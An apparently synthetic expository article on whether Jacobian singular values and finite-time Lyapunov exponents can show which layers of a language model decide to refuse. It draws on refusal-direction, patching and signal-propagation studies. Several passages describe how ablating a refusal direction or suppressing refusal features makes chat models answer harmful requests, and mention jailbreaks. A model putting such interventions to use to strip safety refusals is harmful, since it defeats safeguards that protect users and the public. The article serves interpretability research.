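# Can Jacobian spectra and signal-propagation theory locate where language models decide to refuse?

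## Refusal, the residual stream and the Jacobian

Refusal is when a language model declines a request instead of answering it. For example, a chat model asked how to build a bomb may begin its reply with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Developers train this behaviour into a model after its general training on text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also covers refusals of questions too vague to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that look harmful.

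A language model that refuses a request about a bomb may begin its reply to a similar request about a cake with "Here are the steps". The computations for the two requests diverge somewhere between the last word of the request and the first word of the reply, and researchers would like to know in which of the model's layers. One proposal uses each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that approximates how the layer responds to small changes near a given input. The stretching factors of that matrix measure how strongly the layer amplifies those changes. Signal-propagation theory studies how such changes grow or die out as they pass through a deep network. If refusal begins as a small difference that a few layers amplify into a large one, those layers should stand out. Whether to expect this depends a good deal on what "where the model decides" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

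### Inside a transformer

Chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a running sum: it starts as an encoding of the token itself, and every layer adds its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of moderate size, the vector has 4,096 coordinates. Each layer makes two additions, which Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

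z′ = z + attention(z), and then z_next = z′ + MLP(z′).

The attention step runs several heads in parallel. Each head takes a weighted mix of what the residual stream holds at the current and earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result at the current position. The heads' outputs are summed, so a researcher can remove or replace one head without changing the other heads in that step. Only attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a wide layer of nonlinear units.

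After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

Since refusals open with so few different words, the logits offer a cheap measure of how close a model is to refusing. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, drew up a short list of refusal openers ("I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately") and another of compliance openers ("Sure", "Here", "Certainly"), and defined

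G = log Σ exp(logits of refusal openers) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance openers).

With one word on each list, G is the difference between the two words' logits. If "I" has a logit of 9 and "Sure" a logit of 4, then G is 5, and "I" is about 148 times as likely as "Sure". This kind of number is called a refusal score. It worked well as a label in the model that Foo and Lee studied most closely, where all 300 recorded refusals opened with "I'm" and none of 180 compliant answers began with "I". It predicts the rest of the reply less reliably. Interventions that lowered the score by similar amounts turned 75% of one model's refusals into harmful answers, but none of another model's.

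### The Jacobian of a layer and of a stack

Write h for the residual stream entering a layer and f(h) for what the layer adds, so that h + f(h) comes out. If a small change δ goes in, the change that comes out is approximately Jδ, where

J = I + ∂f/∂h.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) uses this form and treats depth as time, with each layer as one step. The identity matrix I appears because each layer adds its output to an unaltered copy of the stream. The rest of J depends on h because f is nonlinear, so a layer's Jacobian varies with the input.

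An example with two coordinates shows most of what matters. Let the layer add x + y² to the coordinate x, and subtract x from the coordinate y. The output is (2x + y², y − x), and at any input with y = 1 the Jacobian is

```
J = |  2   2 |
    | -1   1 |
```

The layer turns a small change along (1, 1) into one along (4, 0), which is 2.83 times as long, and a change along (1, −1) into one along (0, −2), which is 1.41 times as long. Both the inputs and the outputs are perpendicular. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions. These are its singular vectors, the stretching factors are its singular values, and the full list of factors is its spectrum. The gain along any direction v is the length of Jv divided by the length of v. It cannot exceed the largest singular value, and along (1, 0) it is 2.24. At an input with y = 0, the same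 layer with the same weights has singular values 2.29 and 0.87, so it shrinks changes along one of its singular directions.

Now suppose that only the first output coordinate counts towards refusal. The change along (1, 1) moves the refusal score, but the change along (1, −1) does not, even though the layer makes it 41% longer. So a spectrum measures how much a layer amplifies changes, but not whether those changes affect refusal. Measuring the effect on refusal requires either multiplying J by the gradient of the refusal score or measuring the gain along a direction that other evidence ties to refusal.

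The chain rule gives the Jacobian of a stack of layers as a product, J_n ··· J₂J₁, with each factor evaluated at the stream that the earlier layers produced. Multiplying the singular values of the factors generally doesn't give the singular values of the product. For example, if one layer triples the first coordinate and cuts the second to a third, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a singular value of 3, but together they leave every small change unchanged. Strong amplification over many layers requires each layer to stretch what the previous one has already stretched.

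Attention heads spread a change at one token position to later positions, and a Jacobian computed at a single position leaves out this effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which concepts a model is poised to put into words, therefore differentiates the final-layer stream at each position t′ with respect to a middle-layer stream at the same or an earlier position t.

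### The refusal direction

In the best-known study of refusal inside language models, Arditi and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's residual stream over a set of harmful instructions and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a "refusal direction". The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed the stream's component along this direction, and refused harmless requests when they added the direction to the stream.

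This finding does not show which layer is responsible for refusal because, as Foo and Lee point out, Arditi and colleagues picked the direction at one layer and then removed it at every layer. There is also more than one refusal direction. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for, or wrongly provoke, a refusal. The cosine similarity between two of these directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them nevertheless had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Removing the safety direction, however, left some refusals of vague or impossible requests in place.

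### Patching, ablation and probes

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. In Yeo and colleagues' example, which pairs a bomb request with a cake request, one runs the model on the bomb request, overwrites the residual stream at one layer with the values saved from the cake request, and checks how far the first word of the reply shifts from "I" towards "Here". This can only reveal parts of the model that handle the two prompts differently.

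Ablation removes a component or a direction by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers the average slightly better justified, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. It also warns that ablation tends to push a model further from its normal range than patching does.

A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold. Researchers train it on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the model will refuse. The probe does not change the model's computation.

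### Four meanings of "where"

A property is *readable* at a layer if a probe can decode it from the activations there, as when a probe on layer 10 separates refused from answered requests. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example and argue that such a result shows only that refusal is decodable from the layer. The layer may not compute refusal, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept that shapes both these activations and the reply. Foo and Lee, for example, could tell harmful requests from benign ones almost perfectly at an early layer, but removing the corresponding direction there barely changed the refusal score.

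The output can also be *sensitive* to a layer, meaning that a small change there moves the refusal score a lot. Of the four meanings, a Jacobian directly measures only this one. Attribution patching also relies on sensitivity. It estimates the result of a patch without running it, by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the two activations.

A part is *necessary* if removing it stops refusal, which researchers test by ablating the part or by patching its activation from a harmless prompt into a harmful run. It is *sufficient* if patching its activation from a harmful prompt into a harmless run causes refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. Several different parts can each be sufficient. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), two methods for choosing a small set of weights to edit produced sets that overlapped by only 3 to 6%, yet both sets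 installed refusal. In other cases, no small part may be sufficient. According to *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), no single attention head could restore an explicit refusal in any of the model families examined. Joshi and colleagues argue that even a clean intervention result supports a claim only about the tested conditions, and does not establish that one has found *the* refusal mechanism.

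All four meanings need a token position as well as a layer. In a chat model, a few marker tokens follow the user's text before the reply starts, and the logits for the first word of the reply come from the last of these positions. Joad and colleagues treat this last position as the model's decision state. Earlier positions may hold something else. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens after it. In that work, some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal but left the internal representation of harm intact. Yeo and colleagues likewise found that features for harm feed into distinct features for refusal downstream. If heads in layer 12 copy a signal of harm from the instruction to the last position, for example, erasing the signal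 at the instruction in layer 16 is too late to affect the refusal, but erasing it at the last position in the same layer may stop the refusal.

### Three imagined networks

Networks small enough to work out by hand show most clearly how much the four meanings can differ. In each network below, the refusal score r is 5 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one.

- **Relay.** The stream carries t, which is 1 if the topic is dangerous, and i, which is 1 if the user wants help to do harm. Layer 1 writes d = t × i. Layer 2 writes r = 5d.
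- **Backup.** Layers 1 and 2 each detect harm independently and write 1 into their own coordinates, b₁ and b₂. A later step writes r = 5(1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)), which is 5 as soon as either is 1.
- **Gate.** The stream carries a, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless prompts. A steep S-shaped switch writes r = 5σ(20(a − 0.5)), where σ is the logistic function, close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to 1 for very positive ones.

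| Part under test | Readable? | Sensitive, on a harmful prompt? | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay: layer 2 | yes | yes, gain about 5 | yes | yes |
| Backup: layer 1 or layer 2 alone | yes | no | no | yes |
| Gate: its input a | yes | hardly at all | yes | yes |

Layer 2 only relays the decision, but ranking layers by gain would favour it over layer 1, which combines topic and intent. Layer 2 stretches a small change in d by a factor of 5.1, while layer 1 stretches a small change in t by a factor of 1.4. The derivative of the final score doesn't distinguish the two layers, because a small change in t before layer 1, or in d before layer 2, moves r by five times its size. Patching doesn't help much either. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, a late component's saved activation already reflects every earlier component in the run it came from, so patching it in can restore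 a behaviour by itself. Setting d to 0 just before layer 2, on a prompt where t and i are both 1, does expose the relay. Layer 2 then writes nothing, although the stream still contains everything needed to judge the request.

In the backup network, removing either layer alone leaves r at 5, while removing both lowers it. The derivative ∂r/∂b₁ = 5(1 − b₂) is zero when b₂ = 1, so it doesn't detect the layer's role either. On the harmless prompt, the same derivative is 5, and inserting either layer's signal produces a refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an OR gate, which insertion finds and removal misses. The opposite holds for an AND gate. In the relay's layer 1, for example, restoring only t or only i has no effect on a prompt where both are 0. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore recommends running patches in both directions.

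Trained models do contain backups, though less perfect ones. Some attention heads are inactive until a researcher ablates another head, then replace much of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the replacement compensated for about 70% of what was lost. Ablation can therefore still detect the original head, but it understates the head's importance. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the problem in general form. A patching score mixes a component's own effect with terms that depend on the state of other components. In a well-studied circuit of the small model GPT-2, this hid some components and inflated the scores of others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the absence of dormant parallel circuits among the assumptions behind patching studies.

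The gate is the hardest case for a Jacobian. On a harmful prompt the switch is fully on, and the slope of r with respect to a is 0.0045. Multiplying that slope by the full difference between the prompts predicts that removing a would lower the score by 0.0045, but the actual drop is 5, more than a thousand times as large. Starting from the harmless prompt, which worked for the backup network, does not help here because the switch is fully off and the slope is just as small. The slope is large only near a = 0.5, where it reaches 25, on a request that the network can barely classify.

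## Signal propagation and Lyapunov exponents

The three imagined networks compute refusal by design. Most of the ideas behind the Jacobian proposal come from signal-propagation theory, which researchers developed for untrained networks with random weights.

### Chi in a wide random network

A deep network may never learn if its initial random weights have the wrong scale. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) analyzes how signals pass through a deep network with random weights. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix W, adds a random bias to every coordinate, and applies a nonlinear function φ to each resulting number h. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of coordinates in a layer. These networks have no attention or residual stream.

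In a very wide layer, averages over all the coordinates hardly vary from one random draw of the weights to the next, so mean-field theory describes the layer by these averages and ignores the individual coordinates. The mean of h² settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers, and from then on the coordinates of h are Gaussian with variance q*.

Now add a small change u to h. The Jacobian from one layer to the next has entries Wᵢⱼ φ′(hⱼ), so coordinate i of the next layer changes by

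Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ′(hⱼ) uⱼ.

Squaring this and averaging over the weights removes the cross terms, because the weights are independent with mean zero, and leaves (σ_w²/N) Σⱼ φ′(hⱼ)² uⱼ². Adding up all N output coordinates cancels the 1/N. If u points in a random direction, its squared length therefore grows on average by the factor

χ = σ_w² × (mean of φ′(h)²).

For any matrix, the squared stretch averaged over random directions equals the mean of the squared singular values. So χ (chi) is also the mean squared singular value of the layer's Jacobian. The ReLU, a common nonlinearity, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 1 for half the coordinates and 0 for the rest, which gives χ = σ_w²/2.

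Whether two nearby inputs converge or separate depends on χ alone. Poole and colleagues tracked the correlation between the two inputs' vectors from layer to layer. If the correlation is 1 − ε going into a layer, with ε small, it is about 1 − χε coming out. When χ is below 1, ε shrinks at every layer and the two vectors converge. When χ is above 1, ε grows until the correlation levels off at a lower value. Poole and colleagues call the first regime ordered and the second chaotic.

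The mean squared singular value of the Jacobian over L layers is χ^L. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. In a random network of that depth, a χ of 1.1 gives 1.1³² ≈ 21, so a typical small change grows to √21 ≈ 4.6 times its original length, and a correlation of 0.999 between two inputs falls to about 0.98. With a χ of 0.9, the same change shrinks to 19% of its original length.

A chaotic random network separates a prompt from a copy with a typo as readily as it separates a harmful prompt from a harmless one, so the growth does not depend on what the prompts mean. Once q has converged, χ is the same at every layer.

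*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) used χ to predict which networks can learn. In the ordered regime, the difference between two inputs decays with depth l as e^(−l/ξ), where the depth scale ξ is −1/log χ. This scale is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers at χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at χ = 1. During training, gradients travel backwards through the network and their variance changes by a factor of χ per layer, so they vanish when χ is below 1 and explode when it is above. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on two standard image sets and found that training worked when the depth was not much larger than the depth scale.

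### Dynamical isometry

A mean squared singular value of 1 still allows a wide spread. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole spectrum of a deep random network. In the simplest case, with Gaussian weights, no nonlinearity and χ = 1, the largest squared singular value of L layers is

(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L,

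which is close to 2.72 × L for a deep network. For 32 layers it comes to 88. The network stretches one direction by a factor of 9.4, even though a change in a random direction keeps its length on average.

Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that all the singular values of the network's Jacobian lie close to 1. The network then approximately preserves the lengths of all small changes to its input and the angles between them. Linear networks with orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect, satisfy this condition exactly. Pennington and colleagues proved that ReLU networks cannot achieve it, while networks with an S-shaped nonlinearity can if their weights are orthogonal. In their experiments, networks close to isometry learned orders of magnitude faster than the others.

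### Rank collapse in transformers

With attention, the differences between token positions within one prompt can also vanish. In rank collapse, all the positions end up with the same vector, so the matrix of these vectors has rank one and the vectors no longer distinguish one token from another.

*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) analyses how the vectors at different positions become more alike with depth. It uses a simplified transformer with random weights, where every position attends equally to all positions and a linear function replaces the nonlinearity. Under these assumptions, the attention step adds the same vector to every position. If α is the factor that scales what each step adds to the residual stream, attention on average multiplies the squared length of the positions' common part by 1 + α² and leaves the differences between positions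 unchanged. The MLP step then enlarges both by the same factor. With α = 1, the squared differences therefore halve at each layer relative to the squared length of the common part, falling by a factor of about 4 billion after 32 layers.

Residual scaling prevents this by making α smaller in deeper networks. If α² = 1/L, the relative loss over the whole stack is (1 + 1/L)^L, which never exceeds 2.72. Noci and colleagues prove that without such scaling the correlation between tokens tends to 1 as depth increases, whereas with it the correlation still depends on the input. In practice, collapse harms training. Once all the tokens are alike, the gradients vanish for the weights that determine where each head attends, so training cannot improve them.

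The scaling also limits amplification. In the same simplified model, 32 MLP steps multiply the typical length of a small change by 65,536 when α = 1, but by only 1.6 when α² = 1/32. In the second case, each step increases the length by less than 2%.

Later work dropped the assumption of equal attention. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) studied random attention weights and found that as the prompt gets longer, the largest singular value of the attention matrix stays near 1 while the others shrink as one over the square root of the prompt's length. Even a single attention layer then makes the tokens of a long prompt nearly alike. Nait Saada and colleagues observed the effect in untrained BERT models, and adding residual connections and normalization did not remove it. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes an opposite failure,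 entropy collapse, in which each token attends to a few fixed tokens whatever the input. Its theory gives the range of initial weights that avoids both failures and allows a 60-layer BERT to be trained.

All of this concerns transformers before training. It explains why designers scale weights and residual additions as they do. A trained chat model has evidently avoided total collapse, since its output depends on what the input text says.

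### Lyapunov exponents over a finite depth

In the study of dynamical systems, the usual measure of growth is the Lyapunov exponent. If a small change has length |δ(0)| at the start and |δ(T)| after T steps, its exponent is the limit of

(1/T) log( |δ(T)| / |δ(0)| )

as T goes to infinity. A positive exponent means that nearby trajectories separate exponentially, and a negative one means that they converge. A transformer runs out of layers, so, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, there is no limit to take, and only the finite-time exponents remain:

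λᵢ = (1/T) log sᵢ(T),

where sᵢ(T) is the i-th singular value of the Jacobian of the whole T-layer stack. A direction that grows 4.6-fold over 32 layers has an exponent of 0.048. Poole and colleagues make the same point when they call the behaviour of their networks "transient chaos".

Finite-time exponents are more useful than the infinite-depth exponent for finding refusal because they vary with the input. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* that the infinite-depth exponent of a random network would be the same for every input, so it could not distinguish a harmful prompt from a harmless one. But finite-time exponents are harder to interpret. The critical linear network above, with its 9.4-fold stretch, has a largest exponent of 0.07, which looks like chaos but shrinks towards zero as layers are added.

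An exponent for the whole stack is an average over layers, so it cannot by itself show where growth occurs; that requires each layer's contribution. For example, 32 layers that each stretch a direction by 5% give about the same exponent as one layer that stretches it by a factor of 4.6 and 31 that leave it unchanged.

The standard algorithm for Lyapunov exponents records those contributions. Multiplying all the Jacobians together directly works badly because, as *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) notes, the product quickly becomes ill-conditioned. Suppose that every layer doubles one direction and halves another. After 32 layers the two differ by a factor of about 10¹⁹, more than ordinary computer arithmetic can resolve, and rounding errors swamp the smaller one. The remedy, set out in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020), is to tidy up along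 the way:

1. Start with a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, written as the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Multiply Q by the next layer's Jacobian. The columns are now stretched and no longer perpendicular.
3. Split the result into a new matrix of perpendicular unit columns and an upper-triangular matrix R (a QR decomposition). The diagonal of R holds the growth factors for this layer.
4. Record the logarithms of the diagonal entries, and continue from the new Q.

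Averaging the logarithms over the steps gives the exponents. The method comes from work on long-running systems, including recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. For example, *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and Puelma Touzel, 2020) uses these exponents to monitor whether training is stable.

In a short stack, the estimated exponents still depend on the starting directions. For example, the two-coordinate layer from the previous section has singular values of 2.83 and 1.41, but one QR step starting from the coordinate axes gives 2.24 and 1.79. Such a discrepancy averages out after thousands of steps, but a language model has only a few dozen layers. Multiplying the triangular matrices together and decomposing the product recovers the largest singular values, though it no longer assigns the growth to single layers. The exponents also depend on the units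 used to measure the residual stream.

### Non-normal layers

Eigenvalues are another common way to summarise a Jacobian, but they can badly understate how much it stretches vectors. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies an eigenvector, a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. A matrix with a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors is called normal, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A non-normal matrix can stretch some vectors by much more than the absolute value of any of its eigenvalues.

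Consider a layer that multiplies both of its coordinates by 0.8 and then adds the old second coordinate to the first:

```
A = | 0.8   1  |
    |  0   0.8 |
```

Both eigenvalues are 0.8, so repeated application eventually shrinks every change toward zero. But a change that starts with length 1 along the second coordinate has length 1.28 after one layer and 2.09 after four. It falls below its original length only at layer 13, and by layer 32 it is down to 0.03. The change grows at first because each layer adds a contribution from the second coordinate to the first, and this initially outweighs the decay.

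This matters for refusal because we would expect a refusal mechanism to read one feature and write another. Layer 2 of the relay network in the previous section reads d and adds 5d to the refusal score. Restricted to those two coordinates, its Jacobian has a largest singular value of 5.2, but both eigenvalues are exactly 1, so ranking layers by eigenvalue would miss it.

Fernando and Guitchounts measure non-normality with the Schur form, which writes any square matrix as Q(Λ + N)Q*. Q changes to perpendicular axes, Q* reverses that change, Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. N is zero exactly when the matrix is normal. The Henrici departure is the size of N divided by the size of the whole matrix, where size means the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 0 for a normal matrix and can approach 1. For the relay's layer 2,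 it is 0.96. Training makes the layers of real models considerably more non-normal than at initialization.

### The amplification argument

The case for using these tools to find refusal can now be written out as an argument.

Premise 1: To refuse one request and answer a very similar one, a model must amplify a small difference into a large one.

The second premise is that when a layer amplifies a small difference, its Jacobian has large singular values and the layers around it have a large finite-time Lyapunov exponent.

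Conclusion: The layers with the largest singular values or exponents are the layers where the model decides to refuse.

Premise 2 has the best support, because no gain can exceed the largest singular value. But the premise covers only small changes, and the difference between a request about a bomb and one about a cake may be too large for it to apply.

Premise 1 isn't part of the theory. Poole and colleagues, Schoenholz and colleagues, and Pennington and colleagues studied networks that make no decisions. The premise is also doubtful. "Bomb" and "cake" enter the model as different vectors, so they may differ greatly from the start. A layer could then rotate the direction that encodes harm onto the direction that the unembedding maps to "I'm sorry" without amplifying the difference, since all the singular values of a rotation are 1.

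Even if both premises are true and decisions produce amplification, the conclusion does not follow, because amplification can also arise without a decision. A random network, for example, can stretch a direction ninefold. The theory also gives no reason to single out a layer, because it assigns every layer the same χ. It does provide a baseline. Before treating a large singular value in a trained model as a sign of refusal, a researcher should check how large it would be with random weights.

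The best evidence for the argument comes from small trained classifiers. Storm and colleagues trained networks to sort points in a plane into two classes and computed the largest exponent at each point. In narrow, deep networks, the points with large exponents formed ridges along the boundary between the classes. A similar pattern appeared in a network with 16 layers of 20 units that classified handwritten digits. As an image of a 9 gradually changed into a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary and then fell.

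These ridges lie in input space, and the exponent behind them covers the whole network, so they show which inputs are near a decision boundary but not which layer determines the classification. For refusal, the result suggests that exponents should be high on borderline requests and low on blatantly harmful ones, much as in the gate network. The ridges also faded as Storm and colleagues widened the networks. With enough units, the hidden layers could spread the inputs out in a high-dimensional space where a simple readout separated the classes, even if the hidden layers were untrained. It is unclear whether a language model with thousands of coordinates per layer resembles the narrow networks or the wide ones.

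*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) comes closer to a result about depth. A neural ODE is a network with continuous time in place of separate layers. The study, which also used toy problems, computed exponents from each intermediate time to the end. A ridge in these exponents separated the two classes as the points moved through the network.

*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) examines when such ridges should appear, and its result counts against the argument. It considers two classes of points, each a round Gaussian cloud of the same size, and measures a point's signed distance r from the boundary between them. The ideal classifier assigns the second class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−ar)), where a is a constant. This curve is steepest at the boundary, so an exponent measured from the input to the probability peaks there. But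 the logit is a × r, which has the same slope everywhere, so an exponent measured from the input to the logit is constant and cannot locate the boundary.

That result holds for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the loss also used to train language models. With squared error, which Storm and colleagues used for their points in the plane, Panahi and colleagues prove that the ridge is already present at the logit. A refusal score built from logits corresponds to the case without a ridge. The proof assumes idealised data, so it doesn't rule out a ridge in a chat model. But it shows that a network can draw a sharp distinction without extra amplification at the boundary.

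With three classes, the exponent can even have a local minimum on the boundary between two of them. This happens when the class probabilities there are 35%, 35% and 30%, but at 40%, 40% and 20% the exponent has a local maximum. A small trained network matched the formula's predictions in both cases.

Hidden layers are even less reliable, because they can amplify differences that the output ignores. Panahi and colleagues constructed a classifier with two hidden coordinates, only one of which the output uses. The hidden layer stretches changes by a factor of 1.01 at the true boundary and 2.04 some distance away, where the part that affects the output has dropped to 0.42. They also trained a real network, with four units in each hidden layer, on two interlocking crescents of points. After ordinary training, the hidden layers amplified changes more at 19% of the test points than at the nearest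 point on the boundary. Further training with a penalty designed to concentrate amplification at the boundary reduced this to 0.12%.

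## Jacobian spectra measured in trained language models

The classifiers at the end of the last section had only a few units per layer, while one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has a Jacobian with nearly 17 million entries. Earlier studies of large trained models mostly used approximations or one summary number per layer. Fernando and Guitchounts computed the exact matrices for every layer of three large models. Their results show what spectra look like on ordinary text, which is the baseline a refusal layer would have to differ from.

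### Exact Jacobians in three models

Fernando and Guitchounts studied Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which have 32 layers each, and Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42. For each model, they took 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each passage, and computed every layer's Jacobian at the recorded vector. They repeated the measurements on two earlier versions of OLMo, one of them untrained. The untrained version is a control, because any pattern it shares with the trained model cannot result from training.

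One of their measures is the condition number, a layer's largest singular value divided by its smallest. In Llama, it is around a million in layers 0 to 4, drops to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and rises again to between 100,000 and a million in layers 20 to 31. The pattern is similar in OLMo and Gemma.

A condition number can rise because the largest singular value grows or because the smallest shrinks. In all the trained models, the change comes mainly from the smallest, which collapses at both ends of the stack, while the largest stays fairly steady through the middle and late layers. A very high condition number therefore mostly indicates that a layer nearly erases some directions, so the boundaries between regimes may not show where a model decides to refuse.

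The second measure, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, so early layers mostly move what they amplify into new directions, while late layers mostly keep it in the same ones. Late layers look symmetric because what they add is less sensitive to small changes in their input, so the identity matrix makes up more of the Jacobian. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, self-alignment stayed below about 0.2 at every layer, which shows that the late layers' own computations are not symmetric.

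They also checked whether neighbouring layers stretch the same directions, as strong amplification over many layers requires. In Llama, the overlap between the directions one layer amplifies into and those the next layer amplifies most averages 0.016, the level expected by chance. The next layer therefore typically amplifies the directions a layer has stretched most no more than it amplifies others, and a large singular value in one layer is a poor guide to what reaches the output. However, the measure is too coarse to rule out that layers amplify a single direction in common. One perfectly shared direction out of 64 would raise the overlap by only 0.016, and refusal may depend on very few directions.

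### Effective rank

To study the whole stack, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and computed the effective rank of the product. If σᵢ are the singular values and pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ² is each one's share of the total squared stretch, then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ).

A matrix that stretches n directions equally and maps the rest to zero has an effective rank of n. A matrix with singular values 4 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.25, because the first accounts for 94% of the sum of the squared singular values.

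In Llama, the effective rank falls from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 for all 32 layers. The figure of 436 is probably too low, because the calculation kept only the 512 largest of 4,096 singular values.

| Model | Self-alignment, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Effective rank, whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 42 |
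| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

Comparing OLMo before and after training separates the effects of training from those of architecture. Before training, its late layers are already almost symmetric and its neighbouring layers overlap no more than expected by chance, so neither feature requires training. Fernando and Guitchounts also attribute the division into depth regimes largely to the architecture. Training makes the early and middle layers less symmetric and reduces the stack's effective rank from 326 to 42. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this reduction as two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about eight. The true factor may be larger, because both figures use a cut-off of 512 singular values.

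The narrowing depends on the layers' non-normality. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of every layer's averaged Jacobian, kept the eigenvalues, and multiplied the matrices again. The effective rank of Llama's product rose from 7.1 to 45. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size raised it to 216, so both the size of the entries and their learned arrangement matter.

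A network with an effective rank of 7 can still transmit changes along many more than seven directions. For example, if a stack of layers stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, its effective rank is about 20, yet a small change along any of those 4,095 directions keeps its full size. A refusal signal could lie along one of them and still decide the first word of the reply.

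Training also changes which coordinates of the stream get amplified. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped coordinates whose values rise and fall together across texts, then looked for coordinates linked to several groups. The untrained OLMo gave these coordinates no special amplification at any layer. The trained one amplified them more than others at 24 of 32 layers, though the differences were small. Gemma amplified them less than others at 13 of its 42 layers and more at only 4.

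### What the design leaves out

None of the 1,000 passages is a harmful request. Only Gemma is a chat model. The Llama and OLMo models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. The narrowing occurs in all three, so refusal training cannot be the cause.

Fernando and Guitchounts also ran each layer on a single token, feeding an isolated copy of the layer the vector recorded at the end of a passage. A head that can see only one token always gives it a weight of 1, so the derivative of that weight is zero and the head reduces to a fixed linear map of its normalized input. These Jacobians therefore leave out changes in attention weights, as well as changes that reach the last position from the instruction. If a few heads carry the signal of harm from the instruction to the start of the reply, this method cannot find them.

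Fernando and Guitchounts expect their qualitative findings to hold for other kinds of text. That seems likely for the broad trend over depth. But a test of refusal depends on differences between prompts, which could be large at a few layers without changing the broad trend.

Ostrow and colleagues did include attention between tokens. In four language models, they differentiated the last layer's output with respect to the stream at the middle layer, one token ahead. They used poems and Wikipedia articles in six languages, and fitted power laws to the resulting spectra. A single Jacobian from the middle layer to the last cannot show which intermediate layers amplify.

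### Which parts of a layer amplify

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed separate Jacobians for three components within the model's layers, namely the MLP, attention, and the normalization that rescales the stream before the other two. Their main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They repeated the layer measurements on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

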